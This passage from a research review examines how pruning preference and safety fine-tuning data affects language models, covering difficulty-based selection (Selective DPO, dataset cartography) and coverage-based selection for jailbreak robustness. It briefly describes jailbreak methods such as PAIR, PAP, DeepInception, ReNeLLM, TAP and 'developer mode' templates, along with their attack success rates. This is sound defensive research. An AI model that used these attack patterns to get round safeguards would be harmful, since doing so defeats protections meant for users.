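The implicit reward gap is the DPO margin, and the DPO loss falls as the margin grows. When the same model scores the pairs, keeping those with the lowest validation loss therefore means keeping those with the largest gaps, the opposite of keeping those with the smallest.

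External reward gaps don't measure how hard a preference pair is for the model in training to learn, and a pair that is easy for a judge to label can still be hard for that model. Gao and colleagues sorted preference pairs into three levels by validation loss and found that the gaps in GPT-4's ratings and in a reward model's scores overlapped heavily across the levels.

Two rules meant to select difficult examples can also choose different ones. Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, compared two such rules. One keeps the examples on which a model has low confidence, and the other keeps those farthest from the centre of their cluster. Each rule selected 30% of the data, and the two selections had close to 30% of their examples in common, about what would be expected if both were random.

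### Dataset cartography and the case for difficult examples

The best-known case for keeping difficult examples comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an early pretrained language model, and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label after every pass over the data. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation:

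$$c_i=\frac{p_{i,1}+p_{i,2}+\dots+p_{i,E}}{E}$$

$$v_i=\sqrt{\frac{(p_{i,1}-c_i)^2+\dots+(p_{i,E}-c_i)^2}{E}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of example $i$, $v_i$ is its variability, $E$ is the number of passes, and $p_{i,e}$ is the probability of the correct label after pass $e$.

An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 has a confidence of 0.95 and a variability of 0.03, so it counts as easy to learn. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 has a variability of 0.30 and counts as ambiguous. If the probability never rises above 0.1, the example's confidence and variability are both low, and it counts as hard to learn.

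Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new models on a third of the data, chosen in different ways. One dataset was WinoGrande, which has about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank that the model fills with one of two options. They tested these models on unfamiliar data using the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar puzzles by other researchers. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

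| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7 | 87.6 |

On familiar questions, a model trained on the most ambiguous third of the data scored slightly lower than one trained on the full dataset, but it scored slightly higher on unfamiliar ones. Training on the easiest third gave worse results on both than training on a random selection. The 1.6-point gain over the full dataset on the unfamiliar Winograd questions amounts to only four or five correct answers, because the set has fewer than 300 questions.

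Another experiment in the paper, closer to the question of jailbreaks, trained a classifier to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The unfamiliar test came from Adversarial SQuAD, which includes distracting sentences written to mislead models. Training on a random third of the data lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on the familiar test and 3.4 points on the adversarial one, though errors rose by similar proportions (16% and 19%). Training on the most ambiguous third matched the full dataset's accuracy on the familiar test and beat it by 2.2 points on the adversarial one. So, at least for this classifier, the choice of examples determined whether pruning lowered or raised accuracy on misleading input.

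However, difficult examples were not enough by themselves. On WinoGrande, training worked with the most ambiguous 25% of the data, but with the most ambiguous 17% the model did no better than guessing. Random subsets of the same size still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed the failure and raised accuracy on familiar data above that of a random subset, but accuracy on the unfamiliar test was no better than the random subset's and sometimes worse. Du and colleagues later found a similar limit with other models. Rules that select difficult examples were competitive when they kept more than 30% of the data. Below that, the resulting models did about as well as a predictor that ignores its input, and alignment researchers often keep less than 10%.

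Wrong labels are another problem for rules that keep difficult examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and retrained the model, its confidence in those examples dropped. They used this pattern to flag suspicious labels in the original data and checked a sample by hand. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. Low confidence therefore often indicates a mistake. High variability seems a safer guide, since it means the model sometimes predicts the given label.

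### When the amount of data decides

*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) gives a theory of when to keep the easy examples and when to keep the difficult ones. In its simplest version, a student network learns from the labels of a teacher network, which separates points with a straight boundary. Points far from the boundary are easy and points near it are difficult. When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy points, because they show the student roughly where the boundary is. With plenty of data, the easy points are redundant, and the difficult ones help the student place the boundary precisely. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same reversal in an image classifier.

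This theory might explain why small ambiguous subsets failed on WinoGrande. It is harder to apply to alignment data, because a pretrained model already knows much of what it needs, so even a small alignment dataset might count as plenty. The theory also assumes a teacher that never makes mistakes, whereas preference datasets contain wrong labels.

### Selective DPO and the case for dropping them

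Gao and colleagues argue that difficult preference pairs are harmful when they exceed a model's capacity. They started by checking that difficulty is a stable property. A pair's learned step is the point in training after which the DPO margin $m_t$ stays above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{LS}=\min\{t_0 : m_t>0.4 \text{ for all } t>t_0\}$$

Difficulty was measured on 300 pairs held out of training, so the measure couldn't depend on when the model had seen a pair. Four models learned these pairs in much the same order across ten runs each, with different training samples and random seeds.

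Calculating the learned step takes a lot of compute, so Selective DPO measures difficulty by validation loss instead. The two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.93. The method splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model on each half and uses each model to score the half it has not seen. It does this three times, which takes six models, and averages the three losses for each pair. A new model then trains on the easiest 50% of pairs, in order of difficulty. Shuffling the selected pairs gave similar results, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

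The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 general instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Selective DPO raised the win rate of a Mistral model from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and that of a Llama 3 model from 15.5% to 25.3%. The gain of "9–16%" in the paper's abstract is therefore in percentage points. Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers, which automatic judges often prefer. With a correction for length, the gains were 12.0 points for the Mistral model and 6.7 for the Llama 3 model.

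Larger models benefited from more of the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen 2.5 models on about 7,000 pairs, ordered from easy to difficult, and fitted a curve to the win rate over training. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. This is one small dataset and one family of models, but if the trend continued, much larger models would benefit little from dropping difficult pairs.

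### Whether the difficult pairs are mislabelled

If the difficult pairs mostly have wrong labels, Selective DPO is a kind of label cleaning, and removing those pairs is less worrying. Gao and colleagues think label noise is not the main cause. When they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, the results did not improve.

That test is weak. If a quarter of those pairs had wrong labels, flipping every pair would correct that quarter but corrupt the rest, so performance could stay poor even if wrong labels had caused all of the original damage. In a more careful test, they flipped only the pairs that a reward model judged to be mislabelled, and the win rate rose by less than a point on both models. But Yeh and Li found that flipping suspect labels can be much worse than removing the pairs, so this result doesn't rule out label noise either.

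Examples in the paper's appendix suggest that the difficult pairs are a mixture. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of giggling and baby talk. In one of the most difficult pairs, a similarly gushing response is marked as better, while the rejected response simply answers the question. In another, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the preferred response adds a long description of a ferry route. Gao and colleagues call the most difficult pairs "likely mislabeled", although they also mention complex concepts and unusual styles as causes of difficulty.

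Pairs around the 60% mark, by contrast, have correct labels but require skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. A cutoff at 50% removes these pairs along with the mislabelled ones.

Selective DPO also lowered scores outside the chat tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to chatty answers that the scoring program did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back to 28.6%, so removing that extra tenth of the dataset caused most of its loss.

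A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have missed this. Yet Gao and colleagues suggest using that benchmark to choose the cutoff, and they set their own after experiments on its prompts. Tuning this way finds the subset that works best on everyday requests. The paper has no jailbreak tests, so the same cutoff might also remove protection that AlpacaEval 2 doesn't measure.

### Studies that also favour easy examples

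Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure and a better control. In self-play, the model writes its own responses. For each prompt they sampled five, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a preference pair. They defined a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses:

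$$D(P)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}r_j$$

A low $D$ means a difficult prompt. Training on the most difficult quarter of the prompts gave worse results than training on an equal number from the rest. For the Tulu 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.2% with the difficult prompts and 29.5% with the easier ones.

They then removed the most difficult 30% of prompts for Tulu 3 and the most difficult 50% for a Mistral model, and compared this with removing the same number of prompts at random. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and both columns give win rates in per cent.

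| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3, all prompts | 34.4 | 39.2 |
| Tulu 3, random 30% removed | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Tulu 3, most difficult 30% removed | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| Mistral, all prompts | 29.2 | 20.1 |
| Mistral, random 50% removed | 29.3 | 19.3 |
| Mistral, most difficult 50% removed | 31.0 | 20.6 |

These gains are much smaller than those of Selective DPO, but the random control shows that they don't come from the dataset's smaller size alone. On Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding requests, the gain over the full dataset is only about half a point. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers suggest tuning the cutoff on AlpacaEval 2.

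Low-quality responses don't seem to explain the result. Xiao and colleagues tried to get better results from the difficult prompts by sampling 20 responses instead of 5, and by taking the preferred response from a much larger model, but neither clearly helped. A stronger starting model did help. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned about equally well from difficult and easier prompts, with length-controlled win rates of 34.3% and 34.8%. It has the same number of parameters as the Tulu 3 model, so "capacity" here must partly mean earlier training rather than size.

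Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, tried to remove the effect of label noise. They assumed an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition, and measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between its scores for the two responses. Easier pairs worked better for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat the whole dataset. This is good evidence that wrong labels are not the only reason to prefer easy pairs. The advantage was largest for small models, which fits the idea that model capacity matters.

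A correct but close pair might teach a model little because the difference between two nearly identical responses may be mostly wording, yet DPO still makes one more probable and the other less. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) suggests that such pairs give unstable gradients. In its experiments with ordinary DPO, training on 5,000 pairs with wide reward margins gave better results on AlpacaEval 2 than training on 5,000 with narrow margins. However, the paper argues that a different training method can make use of the narrow ones. *Less is More* (2025) also selects pairs with wide margins, mainly to limit the effect of noisy labels.

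### The opposite rule

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend keeping the difficult pairs. (This is a different Qi from the one who studied the first words of refusals.) They calculate each pair's implicit reward gap using an aligned Llama 3 model and its unaligned predecessor, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

Qi and colleagues base their argument on the size of the gradient. DPO gives more weight to pairs with small gaps, so these change the model more. But a large change helps only if it is in the right direction. Pairs with negative gaps get the most weight, and in these the scoring model gives the higher score to the response marked as worse. Qi and colleagues call such inversions undesirable and leave them out of their theoretical argument. However, their ranking uses the signed gap, so it selects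 the most strongly inverted pairs first. Some of these pairs probably have wrong labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, found that in most task categories a reward model scored the rejected response higher in a noticeable share of pairs.

The rule still did reasonably well. On four datasets, it beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and it matched or beat the full dataset. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single difference from the random 10% is convincing, although all four favour the rule.

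Qi and colleagues also tested a version of Selective DPO's rule at the same keep ratio, and it never beat the random subset on this measure. This may not contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, for two reasons. First, Qi and colleagues describe the rule as selecting for a large margin and low uncertainty in a reward model, which isn't quite Gao and colleagues' method. Second, Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs hurts because only the simplest remain, so a rule that works well when keeping 50% of pairs may fail at 10%.

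### How far the results can be reconciled

Selective DPO and Qi and colleagues' rule both rank pairs by the DPO margin but keep opposite ends of the ranking, so different definitions of difficulty explain less of the conflict than one might expect. However, their scoring models differ. Gao and colleagues train theirs on the other half of the same dataset, so a high loss means that a pair conflicts with the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues' scoring model learned its preferences from other data, so a small gap may mean that the dataset contains something new to the model or that the label is wrong.

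Label noise explains some of the benefit of dropping difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues saw larger benefits on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled examples, than on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. But Wibisono and colleagues' results with an oracle suggest that easy pairs would still have an advantage in clean data.

Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts that difficult examples become more useful as datasets grow. Qi and colleagues' results slightly support this. Their rule's lead over random selection rose from 0.9 points on the smallest dataset (61,000 pairs) to 1.3 on the largest (385,000). But the trend disappears without the correction for length, and the differences are tiny.

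Model capacity seems the most useful explanation, because three studies using different measures all found that weaker models gain more from easy examples. Gao and colleagues report cutoffs for models with up to 14 billion parameters, and even the largest did best with about four fifths of the data. Their results therefore support removing a modest share of the most difficult pairs when training a small model for chat. They give little reason to train a large model on only the easiest fifth, particularly if it will face unusual requests.

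Comparing absolute scores between papers can't settle whether to keep or drop the difficult examples. Xiao et al. report a length-controlled win rate of 18.1% for their starting Tulu 3 model before any preference training, while Qi et al. report 2.6% for the same model.

### Safety tests and misleading answers

A few experiments go beyond ordinary chat. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on each subset and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. In many of the Chat-Hard pairs, the worse response is superficially appealing. The Safety part tests whether the model gives higher scores to refusals when requests are dangerous and to proper answers when they are harmless. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy after training on the full dataset, a random 10% and the 10% with the smallest gaps.

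| Dataset | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | 82.0 / 78.7 / 80.7 | 60.4 / 51.6 / 63.4 | 79.1 / 77.0 / 80.6 | 56.2 / 55.9 / 55.3 |
| Skywork | 86.0 / 86.6 / 88.0 | 68.9 / 64.3 / 77.9 | 80.1 / 77.8 / 84.5 | 83.5 / 63.4 / 61.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 79.5 / 78.4 / 81.0 | 60.3 / 59.8 / 64.3 | 74.2 / 73.8 / 76.3 | 70.6 / 68.9 / 69.0 |
| RLHFlow | 72.9 / 71.5 / 80.6 | 71.3 / 69.4 / 71.0 | 80.8 / 79.1 / 82.2 | 77.2 / 75.6 / 69.9 |

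Random pruning lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points on Chat and 3.9 on the misleading pairs in Chat-Hard, though two of the datasets account for most of the difference. Subsets that kept the difficult pairs beat the full dataset on Safety in every case and on Chat-Hard in three out of four. This is the best evidence here that difficult preference pairs protect against misleading input, and it agrees with the results on Adversarial SQuAD.

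The difficult subset did worse than the full dataset on reasoning every time, by 22 points on Skywork. Selective DPO also lowered mathematics scores by keeping the easy pairs. Keeping only one end of a difficulty ranking, easy or hard, can apparently leave out a whole skill.

Making the difficult subset too small also reduced accuracy. Training on the most difficult 10% of SHP pairs gave 80.6% accuracy on Safety, while training on the most difficult 5% gave 61.8%. This was probably because the smaller subset consisted largely of inverted pairs, many of them with wrong labels. Lack of data can hardly be the reason, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs.

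Judging two finished responses is easier than resisting an attack, so a good reward model doesn't guarantee a robust chatbot. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the trained model's behaviour and favours the opposite rule. Its method, RAPPO, changes the DPO loss to exclude the most difficult and ambiguous pairs, on the grounds that these can dominate the gradient when the starting model is poorly aligned. Toxic responses fell from 6.3% with ordinary DPO to between 2.3% and 2.6% with three versions of RAPPO, though low toxicity is not the same as resistance to jailbreaks. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a benchmark for helpfulness and safety, the helpfulness score rose by 35% and the harmlessness score fell by 21%, but the abstract does not make clear whether a lower harmlessness score is better.

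Dropping high-loss pairs could remove useful jailbreak examples. Suppose a dataset consists mostly of ordinary requests, where the preferred response is a full answer, plus a few jailbreaks, where it is a refusal. A model trained on half of this data may learn to favour full answers even to jailbreaks. Its margin might be 1.5 on a plain harmful request (a loss of 0.20) but −0.5 on a disguised one (a jailbreak, with a loss of 0.97). Selective DPO would keep the plain request and discard the jailbreak, although the jailbreak's label is correct and the model has not yet learned from it.

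Mean reward could cause a similar problem. If the reward model penalises unsafe answers, the prompts that most often elicit them will have low average rewards, and Xiao and colleagues' rule would remove those prompts first. Some safety researchers do the reverse and look for the prompts on which a model fails most often. A developer could reduce the risk by ranking known jailbreaks separately from ordinary requests, so that they are compared only with each other when the subset is chosen. Somebody would still have to check the highest-loss jailbreak pairs by hand, since the ranking can't distinguish a wrong label from an attack that the model hasn't yet learned to refuse.

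## Whether the number or the variety of examples matters more

Difficulty rules score each example separately, so they can keep a thousand hard examples that all train the same behaviour. Coverage rules avoid this by choosing examples that differ from one another. How much that helps depends on how safety training works. If it mostly strengthens a general habit of refusing, any few thousand examples should be enough. If a model has to train on each kind of attack to resist it, a subset that omits some kinds leaves the model vulnerable to them, however large the subset is. A 2025 experiment suggests that the number of examples matters more than their variety, but most other evidence suggests that variety matters too, at least in types of attack.

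Number and variety are hard to separate because a random subset gains variety as it grows. If kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the pool, the expected number of kinds in a random subset of $n$ examples is roughly

$$K(n)=\sum_i\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr]$$

A kind of example that makes up 0.1% of the data has a 39% chance of appearing in a random sample of 500 and an 86% chance in a sample of 2,000. So if a model does better with 2,000 examples than with 500, the reason could be the larger number of examples or the inclusion of rarer kinds.

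### Egida: new topics and new attacks

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, varied the number and the variety of examples in separate experiments. They built their dataset, Egida, from 2,949 harmful requests from nine public sources. They labelled the requests by topic and applied 20 attack styles to them, which gave 61,830 prompts.

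The training and test sets share no topics and no attack styles. The training topics include violent crime, cybercrime and hate, while the test topics are illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health. The training attacks include past-tense rewording, DeepInception's nested fiction and requests hidden in Python or LaTeX code. The test attacks are DAN, seven templates from the tool FuzzLLM, and a "teacher" scenario from ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites a request and places it inside another task. This tests distribution shift more strictly than most studies of safety data do. The separation isn't perfect, because the Python and LaTeX styles in the training set also come from ReNeLLM.

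The researchers made a separate set of preference pairs for each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B). They ran each model on the training prompts and kept only the prompts that got an unsafe answer. They used that answer as the rejected response and a safe answer from another model as the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on increasing numbers of its own pairs.

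Attack success rates fell by 10 to 30 points on the unfamiliar topics and attacks. Three of the models got most of the benefit from the first 2,000 pairs, but Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The full sets had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, so 2,000 pairs is a keep ratio of 31% for the model with the most data and 93% for the model with the least. The result for the model with the least data is weak evidence about pruning, because 2,000 pairs was nearly its full set.

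To test the effect of variety, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on one, two, four or six topics, and on one, two, four, eight or twelve attack styles. More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly. The number of pairs had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety helps with robustness but "is not fundamental", and that a safety dataset should contain at least thousands of examples.

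This result may not extend to pruning in general, because all four models had already been through their developers' own alignment, which included DPO. That earlier training had probably covered many topics and attacks, so a few thousand new pairs could work mainly by strengthening refusals the models had already learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding alignment data to a finished model than about how much of the original data a developer could have discarded.

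The pairs were also far from a random sample, since each came from a prompt on which that model had just failed, and none covered a request it already refused. Two thousand pairs chosen this way may teach the model as much as a much larger number from an ordinary dataset, where a large share of the examples would teach it nothing.

Twelve styles is also a narrow range compared with the 5,688 tactics that Jiang and colleagues found in real conversations. Success rates for single attacks varied only a little between topics but a lot between attack styles, and the most effective attacks differed from model to model, even within the same family. A developer therefore can't use one list of essential attacks to prune the data for every model.

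### ReSA: 500 examples and the attacks they miss

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim for small sets in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, which introduces ReSA, a dataset of 80,426 examples. The examples teach a procedure called Answer-Then-Check, in which the model writes a short hidden summary of the answer it would give, compares the summary with a safety policy, and only then answers or refuses. The reasoning is that a jailbreak can disguise a request, but the harm is usually plain in the answer.

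The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. They report that 500 examples, a keep ratio of 0.6%, gave results comparable to the full dataset. The model made 15 passes over the small subsets instead of two, but it still saw far fewer examples in total, counting repeats.

The tests of these small subsets used plain requests and three attacks: PAIR, PAP and DeepInception. In PAIR, a second language model refines a jailbreak by trial and error; the researchers reused PAIR prompts developed against GPT-4o-mini. PAP uses persuasion and role-play. ReSA includes thousands of PAIR and PAP examples, and a random subset of 500 examples would contain 20 to 25 harmful ones of each. DeepInception is therefore the only attack absent from the training data.

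Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what a subset can miss. About 63,000 of ReSA's examples come from WildJailbreak, and the rest mostly come from PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, a tool that produces variants of human-written jailbreak templates. Cao and colleagues trained one model on the WildJailbreak part alone, another on all of ReSA, and a third on all of WildJailbreak with its ordinary responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that HarmBench's classifier labelled unsafe.

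| Attack | In ReSA? | WildJailbreak, ordinary responses (262,000) | WildJailbreak, Answer-Then-Check (63,000) | All sources, Answer-Then-Check (80,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain requests) | Yes | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| PAIR prompts | Yes | 31.0 | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| PAP | Yes | 19.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 0.6 | 24.9 | 4.2 |
| DeepInception | No | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ReNeLLM | No | 24.3 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
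| TAP | No | 52.1 | 21.1 | 9.9 |

Training on one source of jailbreaks instead of several left the model with more than twice as many failures on ReNeLLM and TAP, which neither version of the dataset contained. There was no such increase on plain requests or DeepInception. TAP is only partly new, because it resembles PAIR with a tree search added, but ReNeLLM works quite differently. With Llama Guard as a second judge, the failure rates were also clearly higher, at 26% against 15% on ReNeLLM and 26% against 14% on TAP. The extra sources made the dataset about a quarter larger as well as more varied. But if 500 examples really can match 80,000, the increase in size alone, of 17,000 examples, should not matter.

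Adding the other sources cut failures on GPTFuzzer from 24.9% to 4.2%, although only 779 of ReSA's examples, about 1%, come from GPTFuzzer. The PAIR and PAP examples may also have contributed to the drop. A random sample of 500 would include about five GPTFuzzer examples, two of them harmful. Cao and colleagues did not test the small subsets on GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM or TAP, so their claim about 500 examples applies only to plain requests, two familiar attacks and one unfamiliar attack that turned out to be easy.

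The table also suggests that better responses can make up for fewer examples. Trained on a quarter as many examples from the same source, the Answer-Then-Check model failed less than half as often on TAP as the model trained on ordinary responses. A check on the draft answer doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt, which may be why it carries over to new attacks. However, the model trained on ordinary responses was much safer against GPTFuzzer.

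### Why more of one attack does not replace another

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* shows most clearly that the number and variety of examples have different effects. A quarter to a half of the attack examples were enough, but leaving out all the examples of one attack usually left the model vulnerable to it. The paper also gives some internal evidence for why this happens.

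In a small model called OLMoE, the researchers compared the sets of experts that their method retrains for FlipAttack, DeepInception and Persuasion. The Jaccard similarity between sets, which is the number of experts in both divided by the number in either, was between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with about 0.07 for random sets. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so any two of the attacks have about half their experts in common. Training on one attack would therefore repair about half of the experts involved in another, and more examples of the first attack would not repair the rest.

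*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* attributes the transfer of protection between attacks to this overlap. Overlap can only be part of the explanation, because it is the same in both directions and so can't account for transfer that was much stronger in one. In tests of OLMoE on new harmful requests, training on Persuasion alone raised the share of harmless responses to FlipAttack from 22% to 55%. Training on FlipAttack alone lowered the share of harmless responses to Persuasion from 20% to 18%. If a developer can train on only a few kinds of attack, the choice of kinds seems to matter, and simply counting them ignores those differences.

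In the same paper, ordinary training on single prompts raised the share of harmless responses to an adaptive multi-turn attack from 0% to only 20%. Training on dialogues from that attack raised it to between 45% and 55%. Like the 30 dialogues that improved LIMA's conversations, these examples supplied a format that the rest of the data lacked.

### Choosing examples for coverage

If variety matters, a developer needs a way to measure it. Li and colleagues count the distinct safety-related features that a set of prompts activates inside a language model. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Their autoencoder was trained on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and has about 130,000 features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or punctuation.

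The first step is to separate the features related to safety from the rest. Li and colleagues run every prompt through the model and count a feature as active if it responds to at least one token. They then compare how often each feature is active in a safety dataset and in Alpaca, a general one:

$$\text{Score}(j)=\log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}-\log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}+\epsilon}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}+\epsilon}$$

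Here $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ are the shares of safety prompts and general prompts that activate feature $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each term is a log-odds, so the score responds to relative differences. Ignoring $\epsilon$, a feature active in 1% of safety prompts and 0.01% of general prompts scores 4.6, while one active in 50% and 40% scores 0.4.

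Li and colleagues chose log-odds so that rare safety features would score highly. But their method treats every feature with a positive score as a safety feature, and the score is positive whenever $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ exceeds $p_j^{\text{gen}}$, so a simple difference in frequency would select the same features. The size of the score matters only for breaking ties between prompts.

The second step builds the subset one prompt at a time. At each step, the method adds the prompt $x$ with the highest value of

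$$\frac{\text{NewCov}(x)}{|x|}$$

where $\text{NewCov}(x)$ is the number of safety features that no selected prompt has activated yet, and $|x|$ is the prompt's length in words. A 15-word request that adds 30 features scores 2, and a 150-word jailbreak that adds 90 scores 0.6. At the start of one run, a 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th. A 212-word request about justifying violent protests ranked 18,773rd, because most of its words were background and its harmful content repeated one theme.

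Without the division by length, this is the standard greedy algorithm for maximum coverage, which provably covers at least 63% as many features as the best subset of the same size. Dividing by length stops long prompts from dominating but gives up that guarantee. The method still works well in practice. When Li and colleagues had a language model label the features independently, their 1,200 selected prompts covered 91.7% of the safety features, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random prompts.

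### Five ways to choose 1,200 examples

Li and colleagues tested whether coverage improves safety by selecting five subsets of 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, each with a different method and each about 5% of the data. They used each subset to fine-tune a Llama model that had no earlier safety training. K-means groups prompts by overall meaning and picks representatives of each group. The figures are unsafe rates in per cent.

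| Selection | HarmEval | S-Eval, plain | S-Eval, jailbreak | SALAD-Bench, plain | SALAD-Bench, jailbreak | Jailbreak-Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.73 | 8.02 | 24.34 | 3.49 | 19.68 | 21.29 |
| Minimum coverage | 2.00 | 6.82 | 26.36 | 2.27 | 21.76 | 20.00 |
| K-means | 1.64 | 7.46 | 24.41 | 2.70 | 17.76 | 19.35 |
| Greedy coverage | 5.82 | 9.25 | 16.91 | 4.41 | 11.78 | 17.42 |
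| Greedy coverage per word | 0.55 | 6.35 | 17.31 | 2.23 | 10.02 | 16.77 |

Selecting examples by coverage per word gave the lowest unsafe rate on five of the six tests. It beat random selection on both plain prompts and jailbreaks, by 7 to 10 points on the S-Eval and SALAD-Bench jailbreaks. The minimum-coverage subset, chosen to be as narrow as possible, did worse than the random one on those jailbreaks but better on the plain prompts of both benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe this subset as performing badly and take that as further support for coverage, but the description is true of only some of the tests.

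Greedy coverage without the length correction had the opposite effect. It was worse than random selection on plain prompts and much better on jailbreaks. The excess adversarial loss $E$, measured against the random subset instead of the full dataset, is about +3 points for minimum coverage on both benchmarks and about −9 points for greedy coverage. Each subset had only one training run, so the +3 could be partly noise, but the −9 is too large to dismiss.

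Prompt length, rather than variety, may explain much of this. Li and colleagues note that longer prompts activate more features and are more often jailbreaks. Greedy coverage would therefore fill the subset with jailbreaks, and minimum coverage would fill it with short, direct requests, so each model would do best on the type of prompt it had trained on most. The best evidence against this explanation is that the per-word rule favours short prompts but still did about as well on jailbreaks as greedy coverage. Testing a random subset with the same mix of prompt lengths would show whether length is responsible.

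K-means was hardly better than random selection on S-Eval's jailbreaks and only slightly better on the other two sets, so variety in overall meaning isn't enough. Two requests about different crimes can be far apart in meaning and still use the same trick. Li and colleagues suggest that k-means picks typical examples from each group, whereas their rule tends to reach rarer ones. The choice of features matters for the same reason. When they trained the autoencoder further on safety text, it gained features for jailbreak templates such as "developer mode" prompts, and the resulting models improved most clearly on jailbreaks.

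Li and colleagues also kept training light in this comparison to bring out differences between the subsets. In their main experiments, which used twice as many examples and a learning rate ten times higher, even a random subset of the same dataset gave much lower unsafe rates on these jailbreaks than the best 1,200 examples did here. More data and heavier training can apparently make up for poor selection, though that random subset also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Li and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the five strategies, so some of the differences between them could reflect a general tendency to refuse.

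### Two kinds of example at a fixed size

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the type of example while keeping the number at 2,400. They trained the same Llama model on their finished dataset, which is half harmful prompts and half harmless prompts that resemble them, and on each kind alone. The figures are percentages, averaged over their benchmarks.

| Training data (2,400 examples) | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused | F1 |
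| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| Harmless lookalikes only | 27.4 | 18.1 | 77.0 |

Replacing half of the harmful prompts with lookalikes halved the refusals of harmless requests. It also doubled the unsafe rate, but from a low level. Adding more harmful prompts would not be expected to reduce these refusals, because harmful prompts don't teach the model to answer harmless questions. This is much stronger evidence that variety matters than the comparison of the five strategies, because the differences are large and the number of examples can't explain them.

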